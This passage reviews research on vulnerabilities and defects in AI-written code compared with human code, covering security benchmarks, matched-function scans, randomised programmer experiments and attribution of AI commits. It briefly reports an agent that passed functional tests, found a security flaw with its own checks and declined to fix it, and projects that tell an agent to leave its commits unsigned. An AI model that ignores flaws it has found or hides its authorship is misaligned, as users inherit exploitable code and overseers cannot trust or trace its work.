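Users rarely mention security, and the effect of Wu's added reminder shows that this explains part of the gap, but not all of it. Even with the reminder, 47% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions were vulnerable. Results also depend heavily on the type of weakness. Without the reminder, the six agents together produced correct and secure solutions in 34% of memory-safety tasks but in less than 1% of tasks about exposing private information, and the reminder barely helped with the latter. Wu and colleagues point out that checking the length of a list is part of writing good code anyway, while deciding which data a page may reveal requires a policy that nobody wrote down. A human programmer given the same request might not guess the policy either, so some of these failures may be due more to the tests than to the models.

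Wu and colleagues also suspect that developers train agents mainly to pass functional tests. In one case that fits this well, the Chinese model Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports files, wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it loaded the files with a setting that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program, and it failed all four security tests. In other tasks, its own tests revealed a security problem, but it found reasons not to fix it. Functional training would produce this behaviour, but other things might too, and none of these benchmarks compares otherwise identical models trained with and without rewards for security. The flat 14% from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6 suggests that better function does not by itself make code more secure. The later rise to 43% shows that the lag can shrink quickly, as it did for Anthropic's models on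 Veracode's test.

Agents may also overlook existing code that matters for security. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) describes 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, for which experts marked the existing code that enforces or undermines security. Agents looked at the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their attempts. Compagna describes a case in which an agent did read the relevant code. In Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, the original code let anyone on the network read the error log. Before writing anything, Fable 5.1 read how the project serves fixed files, noticed that such files bypass the login check, and put the log on a page that requires a login.

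But insecure existing code can lead agents to write insecure code. Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks and changed only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was not, and the average gap across five agents was 35 percentage points. They chose tasks with a close match elsewhere in the project, so the usual effect is probably smaller. For web back ends, where the neighbouring applications were unrelated to the task, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points on average and secure ones raised it by 4.4. A warning not to copy bugs removed the harm for Opus 5 but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

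Missing context can't explain the failures on BaxBench, where there is no existing code to read. In Wu's test, security also didn't fall when agents had to write more of the project themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol did best on the largest tasks, where nearly a third of its solutions were correct and secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in flawed code tends to follow the flawed design around it, while an agent with more freedom can choose a safer design.

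Training data may have a similar effect. Wu's security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. The benchmark counts these as model failures, although a person originally wrote the vulnerable code.

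## The same function written by a person and by a model

None of the tests described so far had people and models write the same code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, had three models write each one again from its description, and scanned every version. Studies of merged code, such as Mao and colleagues' (2026), have no second version of each function to compare.

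The study extends *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), which found human code more secure in Python and Java, the only two languages it covered. The results for C do not fit that conclusion.

### What the models had to work with

The human functions came from about 34,000 public projects on GitHub. Each had a docstring, a short note on what the function does. The models received this description and the function's signature, which gives its name and inputs. A C example might look like this:

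```c
/* Store the user's name in the record. */
void set_name(struct record *r, const char *name)
```

Each model had one attempt at writing the rest, without tools, security advice or any other code from the project.

Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, object that this arguably gives the model a different task from the person's. The person knew the rest of the project and may have written the description only after the code. The human functions also come from published projects, where colleagues may have reviewed and repaired them, while the models' versions are first drafts. Both differences favour the people. However, some of the original functions may well have been in the models' training data, which would make the models' code more like the human code and hide part of any gap.

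The models are also old. GPT-3.5 wrote the OpenAI versions in Python and Java in April 2023, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from 2025, wrote the ones in C. DeepSeek-Coder, from 2023, and Qwen2.5-Coder, from 2024, wrote versions in all three languages. Current models are far more capable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the leading system solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix reported problems in real projects. Kadam also compared 13 current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more secure code. The rates below therefore probably overstate how often a scanner would flag a current model's code.

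### Security findings in three languages

Improta and colleagues scanned all the code for security weaknesses with Semgrep. The table gives the share of functions with at least one finding.

| Writer | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-3.5 (Python and Java) or gpt-oss-20B (C) | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

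People did better than the models in both Python and Java, although Qwen came very close in Python. In Java, the gap between DeepSeek and Qwen was much larger than the gap between Qwen and people, so a single figure for "AI code" would mean little. Writing sensitive information to logs and leaving debugging code in place account for 62% of DeepSeek's Java findings.

In C, people had a lower share than two of the models but a higher share than Qwen. The switch from GPT-3.5 to gpt-oss can't explain this change, because DeepSeek and Qwen, which wrote code in all three languages, also did much better relative to people in C than in Java.

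In C, the models' advantage over people is even clearer among the most serious findings. Semgrep grades each finding by how directly an attacker could exploit the pattern. Human C code had 13,565 findings in the top two grades, compared with 11,491 for DeepSeek, 6,580 for Qwen and 5,941 for gpt-oss. In Java the order was reversed, with 889 for human code, 1,409 for Qwen and more than ten times the human number for DeepSeek.

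C differs because the programmer has to manage the computer's memory by hand. For example, the standard function `strcpy` copies text without checking that it fits in its new location. If the text is too long, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program. This weakness, called a buffer overflow, made up half of the findings in human C code. The models' code had between 23% and 51% fewer buffer overflows, but it had more race conditions, in which an attacker changes something, such as a file, after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Human code had 3,089 race condition findings, and the models' code had between 3,739 and 6,593.

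In Python, the models' typical weakness was letting outside text become part of a shell command. GPT-3.5's code had 13,419 such findings and human code had 2,243. About half of the findings in the human Python code were missing checks for unusual conditions, and Semgrep gives most of these its lowest severity grade. The Python totals therefore understate the gap between human and model code in serious weaknesses.

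### Different kinds of defect

To find defects other than security vulnerabilities, Improta and colleagues used a separate scanner for each language and left out rules about style and documentation. In every language, the scanner flagged a smaller share of functions from at least one model than from people, and a larger share from at least one other. In Python, for example, it flagged 39% of functions written by GPT-3.5, 55% of those written by people and 62% of those written by Qwen.

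The kinds of defect differed more consistently. Human Java code had many functions with too many branches, which is typical of programs that have grown over years. The models more often left debugging messages in the code or ignored some of a function's inputs. In C, people left 17,435 inputs unused, compared with 22,567 for gpt-oss, 52,932 for Qwen and 87,606 for DeepSeek.

One rule accounts for nearly half of the findings in human-written Python. Programmers start a name with an underscore to mark it as internal to one part of a program, and the rule flags other code that uses it. People often do this on purpose. Some of the warnings may also result from scanning each function on its own, which can make it look like outside code even when it isn't. Without this rule, the human total falls from 429,247 findings to about 227,000.

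This weakens Improta and colleagues' argument that a rule's false alarms cancel out when the same rule applies to every writer, because people used internal names far more than GPT-3.5 did. The researchers acknowledge this exception. They also inspected a random sample of findings and saw no systematic errors, but did not estimate an error rate.

### How the denominator reverses the result

The human C functions had more security findings in total than any model's, but they were much longer. Multiplying the number of functions (280,518) by the average length of each version gives about 7.41 million lines of human code and 4.07 million lines from gpt-oss. Dividing the findings by those totals gives 7.8 findings per thousand lines of code (KLOC) for the human code and 11.8 for gpt-oss. The last three columns below use the same kind of calculation.

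| Writer (C only) | Lines per function | Findings | Per 1,000 functions | Per KLOC | High-severity per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.4 | 58,061 | 207 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14.5 | 48,222 | 172 | 11.8 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 7.1 | 49,907 | 178 | 25.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.5 | 36,973 | 132 | 10.5 | 1.9 |

The comparison between human and gpt-oss code therefore depends on the measure. Human code had 20% more findings per function but about a third fewer per line. The human findings were concentrated in fewer functions, so the share of functions with any finding was slightly lower for human code (8.9%) than for gpt-oss (9.4%).

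The models' advantage on serious findings in C also depends partly on whether the rate is per function or per line. All three models had fewer serious findings per function than people did. Per line, only gpt-oss had a lower rate than people, while Qwen's was about the same and DeepSeek's was three times as high.

Another weakness of line counts is that they depend on how researchers measure them. The 2025 and 2026 papers report the same 34,250 security findings for Qwen's Python code, but the average length of its functions was 4.5 lines in the first paper and 7.2 in the second, so the rate per KLOC falls from about 27 to 17.

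### Short functions and missing checks

Which figure is fairer depends on why the models' functions are shorter. Suppose a person completes the earlier example like this:

```c
void set_name(struct record *r, const char *name) {
    if (r == NULL || name == NULL) {
        log_error("missing record or name");
        return;
    }
    strcpy(r->name, name);
}
```

A model writes this instead:

```c
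void set_name(struct record *r, const char *name) {
    strcpy(r->name, name);
}
```

Both versions contain the same possible buffer overflow, so both have one finding per function. The person's version has 143 findings per KLOC and the model's has 333. The person's version is better, because the model's version crashes if the record or the name is missing. But its rate per KLOC is lower only because it is longer, and would be just as low if the extra lines did nothing useful.

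If both versions do the whole job, the number of faults per function is a fairer measure than the number per line, because a program needs the function only once, however many lines it takes. But this measure makes the model look better than it should if its version is incomplete, because someone will have to add the missing code and may introduce more faults.

Improta and colleagues believe that the models systematically leave out error handling and unusual cases. They infer this from the models' shorter functions and fewer branches, and did not run the code to see what was missing. The unused inputs are some evidence for their view, since a function that ignores an input may be ignoring part of its task. This evidence is strong for DeepSeek, which left five times as many inputs unused as people did, and weak for gpt-oss, which left only 29% more. Some omissions may also occur because the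 description given to the model lacks necessary details, such as that the project logs every missing name.

The two rates give a rough range for gpt-oss. If its functions were already complete, it would have 17% fewer findings per function than people. If they all had to be as long as the human ones to be complete, and the added lines were as risky as the existing ones, it would have about 313 findings per 1,000 functions, or 51% more than people. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because lines that check for errors seldom copy text or run commands, but either writer could still have fewer findings per function.

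Improta and colleagues also tested whether complicated code has more defects after adjusting for length, which is roughly like comparing only functions of the same size. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when two measures are unrelated. Among human Java functions, the correlation between the number of branches and the number of defects was 0.49 before the adjustment and 0.13 after it. For security findings, no measure of a function's structure had an adjusted correlation stronger than 0.21 for any writer. A team therefore can't rely on complexity scores to find the functions that most need a security review.

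These results give some support to counting by line, since longer functions tend to have more defects. However, a correlation doesn't show that doubling the length doubles the findings, which is the assumption behind a rate per KLOC.

### Functions that the scanner cannot read

Empty answers and code too malformed for Semgrep to parse count as functions without security findings in the percentages above, so these failures can improve a model's score.

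Empty or malformed code matters most for Qwen in C, where it made up 16.2% of the model's answers, compared with 4.1% of the human functions. Excluding it raises the share of functions with a finding from 6.7% to 8.0% for Qwen and from 8.9% to 9.3% for humans. Qwen's share is still lower, but the gap shrinks from 2.2 percentage points to 1.3. In Java, the same correction raises DeepSeek's share from 19.6% to 23.1%.

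Even the corrected figures may understate the rate of findings in the models' code. Improta and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which could have cut off long functions. If the missing functions were mostly long ones, they would probably have had more findings than the rest.

### A newer model on tasks chosen for trouble

Improta and colleagues built CQBench, a set of 27,346 of the original tasks, for testing later models. They kept a task only if at least two of the three models had each written code with three or more findings, including at least one type of problem in common. They then gave 600 of these tasks, 200 in each language, to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. The model had one attempt at each task and no instructions about quality or security.

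| Share of functions with... | Writer | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any security finding | People | 15.5% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | 16.0% | 46.5% |
| A high-severity security finding | People | 1.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 14.0% |
| Any other defect | People | 62.0% | 57.5% | 72.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.0% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Claude's code had 933 findings of ordinary defects in total, about the same as the 947 in the human code. Claude was also much less prone to writing short functions. Its code was 99% as long as the human code in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C, so measuring defects per line instead of per function would hardly change the comparison in Python and Java.

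Claude did worse on security, with findings in 30.2% of its functions across all 600 tasks, compared with 22.7% of the human ones. The difference was clear in Python, borderline in C and small enough to be chance in Java. Claude's Python code had 26 findings for unsafe system commands, while the human code had eight. GPT-3.5 had the same weakness three years earlier. This result may already be out of date, since Opus 5.5 scored 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on Veracode's test.

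The way these functions were selected raises the rates, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary code has a finding. Among the human-written Python functions, 5.6% had a security finding in the full collection, compared with 15.5% in this sample. In C, the share rose from 8.9% to 40.0%.

Scaling Claude's figures down by the same factor would not solve the problem, because the selection may also exaggerate the gap between Claude and the person. A task entered CQBench because older models had trouble with it, whether or not the person did. If Claude shares some of those models' habits, the benchmark will contain many of its weak spots and fewer of the mistakes people tend to make. There is good evidence that Claude does share them, since on 62.8% of the tasks its code had a finding of the type that had qualified the task for the benchmark. SusVibes has the opposite bias, because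 its tasks come from mistakes that people made.

### Forum answers as the human code

The result also depends on which human code the researchers choose. *Human vs AI* (Lee, Ju and colleagues, 2026) used 113 questions about C from Stack Overflow, all newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The human code was the first version of the answer that the questioner accepted. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every question three times.

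Lee and colleagues counted calls to risky functions, such as `strcpy`, that are safe only if used carefully. They then used three scanners to judge which calls were dangerous. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Writer | Risky calls per program | Share judged dangerous | Dangerous calls per program | Dangerous calls per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 54% | 0.27 | 10 |
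| GPT-5 | 2.71 | 34% | 0.93 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.39 | 42% | 1.00 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.92 | 44% | 0.85 | 12 |

The models used risky functions four to five times as often per program as people did, but a smaller share of their calls was dangerous. As a result, the models made more than three times as many dangerous calls per program as people, but almost the same number per line.

Here the models wrote longer code than people did, the reverse of Improta's study. The counts imply an average of about 27 lines for people and between 70 and 100 for the models. The prompt asked the models for a complete C program, while a person answering a question may post only the lines that matter. A rate per program therefore makes the models look worse because they wrote more of the program, and the rate per KLOC is probably the better guide. The human sample contained only 57 risky calls,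 so the 54% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and Gemini's 44% is within it.

GPT-3.5 compared better with human code in an older study, *Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024), than in Improta's. The older study compared 108 Java code samples from Stack Overflow with GPT-3.5's answers to the same security-related questions. GPT-3.5's code had 248 findings and the human code had 302, though slightly more of GPT-3.5's samples had at least one (87 to 83). In Improta's Java data, GPT-3.5's code had more than two and a half times as many findings as the human code. Hamer and colleagues used a different scanner and a narrower set of questions. Their human code also came from forum answers, which are often quick demonstrations, whereas many of Improta's human-written functions came from popular, maintained projects.

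Choosing only the best human code causes the opposite problem. Egli and Balebako tested their method on 13 programming exercises, using published human solutions that included some from highly ranked competitors. Every human solution worked, while five OpenAI models produced correct answers in 67% of the planned attempts. Egli and Balebako point out that this result is weak evidence about typical programmers. Their scanner found too few security problems to rank the people and models. The problems it did find clustered by exercise more than by model, and people seemed to make the same mistakes as the models on the same exercises.

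## Experiments with programmers who do and do not use AI

The tests described so far mostly evaluate code as the model first wrote it. A programmer using an assistant can reject a suggestion, edit it, test it or ask again, so the finished code may be better than the model's draft. It may also be worse than what the programmer would have written alone, if they accept a suggestion instead of looking up the safe method.

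Comparing programmers who use AI with those who don't can't isolate the tool's effect, because the two groups may differ in skill. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) sorted volunteers by whether they liked working with AI, and the AI group had more Java beginners and fewer experts. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the tool at random. With enough people, the groups will then be similar in skill and other traits, so any clear difference in their results can be attributed to the tool.

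### Two experiments from 2022

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave five short tasks to 47 people, most of them university students. They randomly assigned 33 to have an assistant based on Codex, OpenAI's coding model at the time. The other 14 worked without it. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the internet. Two raters judged each answer. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

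| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Sign a message (Python) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 12 of 33 (36%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

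People who used the assistant did worse on every task except the one in C. In the folder task, the assistant often suggested checking only that the file's path started with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secret.txt` passes that check but leads out of the folder. People who got this right either knew they had to resolve the path first or found out online. Perry and colleagues suspect those with an assistant searched less.

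The statistical evidence is weaker than the phrase "significantly less secure" in the paper's summary suggests. The rates of some individual mistakes did differ significantly. For example, 36% of assisted answers to the database task allowed SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others (p = 0.041; chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). But in an analysis that adjusted for experience and security training, no single task met the stricter threshold the researchers had set to allow for testing several tasks. The result for all five tasks together in that analysis narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.056).

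A few months earlier, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues had reported a more reassuring result in *Lost at C* (2022). They asked students to write 11 functions in C for a shopping list, and gave half of the students, chosen at random, suggestions from a weaker version of Codex. The students had two weeks and a set of basic tests. Of the 105 who signed up, 58 submitted code. Three researchers spent 22 hours reading it together without knowing which group each program came from.

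Among functions that compiled, the assisted group had 2.21 severe weaknesses per function and the control group had 2.09, but the assisted group had fewer per line. The assisted group also produced more functions that compiled (204 compared with 139), so it had more severe weaknesses in total (451 compared with 290).

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, so Sandoval and colleagues tested whether they could rule out the assisted group having a rate of severe weaknesses per line more than 10% higher than the control group's. They took the 10% margin from medical trials. They could rule out an increase that large for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), although the assisted group's average rate in those functions was 22% lower.

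They also traced where the assisted group's bugs came from. The students typed 60% of the code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the bugs, so the model's suggestions were about as faulty as the students' own code. But the students did not filter out the model's mistakes very well. One common bug was storing a reference to an item's name instead of a copy, which fails if the program later frees the original. The bug appeared in the work of 24 assisted students, and in 17 of those cases it came first from a suggestion.

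### Why the two experiments disagree

The tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. Perry's Python and JavaScript tasks each depended on one or two security decisions, such as which encryption library to use, so a single bad suggestion could make the program insecure. In Sandoval's C task, almost every line that handled memory was a chance to make a mistake, and students working without AI made plenty. Perry's C task showed no clear harm from AI either. In Improta's scans of matched functions, models also did better relative to people in C than in Python. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes another study in C, by Asare and colleagues, in which Copilot improved security on the more complex problem and made no significant difference on the simpler one.

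Differences between the participants are a less likely explanation, since both experiments relied mainly on students. A weak model can't explain Perry's worse results, because Perry's experiment used the stronger version of Codex.

The two experiments also scored answers differently. Perry and colleagues judged whether each answer was secure, while Sandoval and colleagues counted weaknesses. Sandoval's students averaged about two severe weaknesses per function, so Perry's method would have failed most of them in both groups and could have hidden a real difference between the groups. Neither experiment was large enough to measure the effect precisely, so the true effects may be closer together than the main results suggest.

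### Confidence in insecure code

In Perry's experiment, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure on average for all five tasks, even though their answers were usually less secure. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Within the assisted group, people whose answers were insecure trusted the assistant more than people whose answers were secure did. This comparison was not randomised, so it may only mean that people who knew more about security were more careful and more sceptical. Most of the secure answers (87%) differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested.

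Mousavi and colleagues tested professionals with a newer model. Each of their 44 programmers did one Java task with Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different one without AI. The researchers randomly chose which task came with Copilot, and told all the programmers that their code would be checked for security. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to connect a program to a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which gives the program access without the user's password.

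Copilot helped people write working code. With it, 20 of 22 people completed the Gmail task, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22, in 62 minutes, without it. But no program for either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For instance, none of the encrypted connections checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could have impersonated the server.

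Only three of the 44 programmers said that the code they had written with Copilot was insecure, and eight said so of the code they had written without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Programmers clearly overestimate the security of their code even without AI, but it is uncertain how much an assistant adds to this overconfidence.

Only two of the 44 participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues later returned to the saved conversations and made one more request, asking Copilot to review the code and improve its security. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings and 42% of the missing server name checks, but added none of the missing OAuth protections.

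### How large a difference a small experiment can miss

Since every program in Mousavi's experiment had some flaw, the share of fully secure programs was 0% in both groups and can't show whether Copilot helped. Individual mistakes are more informative. In the connection task, 18 of 22 programs written with Copilot allowed an outdated form of encryption, compared with 19 of 22 written without it. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit these counts reasonably well:

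```
Difference      = 18/22 − 19/22 = 81.8% − 86.4% = −4.5 points
Standard error  = √(0.818 × 0.182 / 22 + 0.864 × 0.136 / 22) = 11.0 points
95% interval    = −4.5 ± 1.96 × 11.0 = −26 to +17 points
```

Copilot might have prevented this mistake in about a quarter of programs or caused it in about a sixth, and the experiment could easily have missed either effect. The formula used for this interval is rough for such small groups, but a more accurate one gives nearly the same range, −27 to +18 points. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 410 people in each group.

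The same calculation for Perry's encryption task gives a difference of −22 points in the share of secure answers, with an interval from −51 to +8. This suggests harm but is compatible with anything from a very large harm to a small benefit.

### GitHub's test of code quality

*Does GitHub Copilot improve code quality?* describes a larger experiment that GitHub, which sells Copilot, ran about two years after the product's public release. GitHub recruited 243 programmers with at least five years of Python experience and asked them to write part of a web server for restaurant reviews. It received 202 valid programs, 104 written with Copilot and 98 without. Programmers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten functional tests. Mousavi's Gmail task also showed a large gain in working code, but Perry's assisted group had a lower share of correct answers on four of five tasks.

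The company then had participants review the programs without knowing who had used Copilot. They found an average of 4.63 "code errors" per Copilot program and 5.35 per program written without it. GitHub's definition of code errors covers problems such as unclear names, long lines and missing documentation, and excludes anything that stops the code from working, so the result concerns code smells rather than bugs. Reviewers also rated Copilot programs between 2% and 4% higher for readability, reliability, maintainability and conciseness, and were 5% more likely to approve them.

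Computing's *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?* reported that developer Dan Cîmpianu criticized the task as too simple and probably well covered by Copilot's training data, and the reviews as not rigorous enough. His first objection limits how far the result applies to unusual or complicated work, but the result is still relevant because programmers write many ordinary web servers.

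GitHub says at least ten people reviewed each program, but it counted only 1,293 reviews, enough for at most 129 of the 202 programs. Its description of the method does not explain how it chose which programs to review. If reviewers saw only programs that passed the tests, the comparison was no longer fully random, because Copilot had affected who passed.

Company trials described by Borg and colleagues provide little more evidence on defects. In a six-week experiment with about 100 people at ANZ Bank, those with Copilot wrote code with fewer bugs and code smells, but the bank did not publish all the details of its method. In trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another company, Copilot users completed 26% more tasks. The only measure of quality in these trials was how often the code built successfully. That rate fell at Accenture but did not change in the combined results.

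### Code that someone else has to extend

Borg and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next programmer to work with. In the first phase, programmers added a feature to a Java web application, producing 39 valid solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new programmers, who had to add another feature without AI. Seventy-five people completed the second phase, and almost all the participants across the two phases were professionals.

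| Second phase | Starting from AI-assisted code | Starting from unassisted code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Average CodeHealth score | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |

CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 that falls as a scanner finds more code smells, and test coverage is the share of lines that the program's tests run. None of the differences was statistically significant. A further analysis suggested a small CodeHealth advantage when the first programmer was a habitual AI user.

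These results are good evidence against a very large effect on the CodeHealth score, but the range for time includes both a big saving and a noticeable delay. The times are rough because nearly half of participants in the two phases took breaks, and many of them had to estimate their working time. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase. With 75, they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

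The study randomly assigned only the second group of programmers, while those in the first group had chosen whether to use AI. Since the AI users were less experienced in Java, their code might have been worse without AI, so the similar results could hide a benefit. Borg and colleagues adjusted for skill, but only with each programmer's self-rating on a three-step scale. Adding one feature is also too little work to show problems that build up over years.

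### The lack of experiments with agents

All these experiments used tools that newer ones have replaced. Perry and Sandoval used models from 2022, GitHub's and Borg's experiments date from 2024, and the professionals in Mousavi's study used GPT-4o, released in 2024. Almost no participants handed a whole task to an agent. Randomised experiments that give people coding agents and then count defects or vulnerabilities are hard to find, if any exist.

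Two related studies were published in 2026. *(Im)Paired Programming* found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding, which could make later mistakes harder to spot. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* resembles Borg's second phase, but has an agent build on code from a person or from another agent. It found that the work of maintaining agent-written code grows as others reuse or extend it. This does not directly contradict Borg's result, because an agent may struggle with different code than a person would.

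The results of the older experiments may not apply to agents. Models now write more secure code, as Veracode's tests and the attack-based benchmarks showed, but people using agents may read much less of it. An experiment on people who approve each suggestion cannot show which change matters more.

New experiments are also becoming harder to run. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has run randomised trials of how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. It reported that a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered. People who still agree to work without AI may be the ones who gain least from it. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving every participant an agent and randomly varying how they use it, for instance by requiring half the participants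 to read every change. That would show how to use agents more safely, but not whether the code has fewer defects than code written without them.

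## Identifying AI-written code and choosing human code to compare

Researchers know who wrote each program in a benchmark or an experiment, but in an ordinary repository they have to infer it from traces that people and tools leave behind, which is called attribution. They also have to choose human code that makes a fair comparison. Mistakes in either step can change the measured ratio of AI to human defect rates as much as a real difference in quality can.

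### Traces in commits and files

Many coding tools add a signature, like the last line here, to the message that describes a commit:

```
Fix date parsing in the export menu

Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories for four traces of AI tools: signatures, bot accounts, tags in authors' names, and configuration files that the tools read. They checked 495 matches by hand to estimate each method's precision, the share of its matches that are correct. Mao and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, instead looked for comments in which programmers said that AI had written the code.

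| Trace | Example | Precision | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The author is `devin-ai-integration` | 100% | Work that a tool commits under a person's name |
| Message signature | `Co-authored-by: Claude` | 75% in October 2025 data, 91% in April 2026 data | Tools that add no signature, and users who turn it off |
| Author-name tag | `Jane Smith (aider)` | 79% in October 2025 data, 87% in April 2026 data | Most tools, because few use tags |
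| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` | 92% | Which commits the tool wrote |
| Comment in the code | "generated by ChatGPT" | 87% for functions, 98% for files | AI code whose author left no comment |

Searching for bot accounts is the most precise method, but it can also miss the most commits. In the October 2025 data, searching for them alone found 28,154 (3.3%) of the 850,157 Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus identified by combining methods. The larger number is also uncertain, since some signature matches were wrong and many commits have no signature.

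Some false matches occur because people share names with AI tools. None of the eight matches checked for the author name "Claude" in the October data was the AI tool. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for AI credits in the fixes for vulnerabilities announced in public security advisories. They discarded 29 of 498 advisories because the credited "Devin" was a person, and the same contributor accounted for 28 of the 29.

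Better search patterns can avoid most of these errors. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author and co-author fields for three tools' names, and all 500 matches it checked were correct. In *AgentTorrent*, Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) estimated a precision of 99.96% for a much longer list of patterns, although Claude agents did the checking. In a random sample of 1,000 commits, their patterns found 18 of the 19 that credited one of six AI tools. Patterns taken only from the tools' documentation would have missed about a quarter of the credited commits in their full collection.

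A correctly identified credit doesn't prove that AI wrote the code. Of the 184,386 commits crediting Copilot in the same collection, 21% did so only because someone had accepted a suggestion from a Copilot code review. In April 2026, Microsoft's VS Code editor briefly credited Copilot by default, even on commits where it had not helped, according to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*. A check based only on commit messages would count those false credits as correct.

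The opposite error, missing AI code that leaves no trace, is harder to measure. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) studied 128,018 GitHub projects and found signs of agent configuration files in 15,467. They could link commits to an agent in only 61% of those projects. Developers on some of the others may have tried an agent and given up, but some developers switch off the agent's signature or commit its work themselves. The researchers found projects with instructions telling Claude Code not to sign its commits.

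Most traces also don't show which model wrote the code. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the same researchers note that Copilot can run models from several companies without recording which one it used. A study of Copilot commits therefore can't easily show whether newer models make fewer mistakes.

### Different agents in commits and pull requests

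A project can "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into one when merging, and this can remove the signatures. This is probably why Codex is nearly absent from commit records. AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests, includes 84,704 repositories where Codex proposed code, but Khosravani and Mockus found Codex commits in only 37 of them. Conversely, AIDev omitted 79% of the repositories with identifiable Claude Code commits from the same months.

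Devin appears often in both records, but its work differs between them. New features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but only 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. Khosravani and Mockus conclude that the type of work depends more on how people deploy an agent than on which agent they use. The unit of counting may also explain part of the difference, because a pull request for one feature can contain several commits that fix its first version. Either way, comparing an agent's pull requests with people's commits would largely compare new features with bug fixes.

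### Classifiers that read the code

A classifier like the one Daniotti and colleagues used can find AI code that has no explicit sign of AI use. Detectors made for ordinary text are a poor substitute. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven of them on code and found that they performed poorly because code's grammar and structure differ from those of ordinary text.

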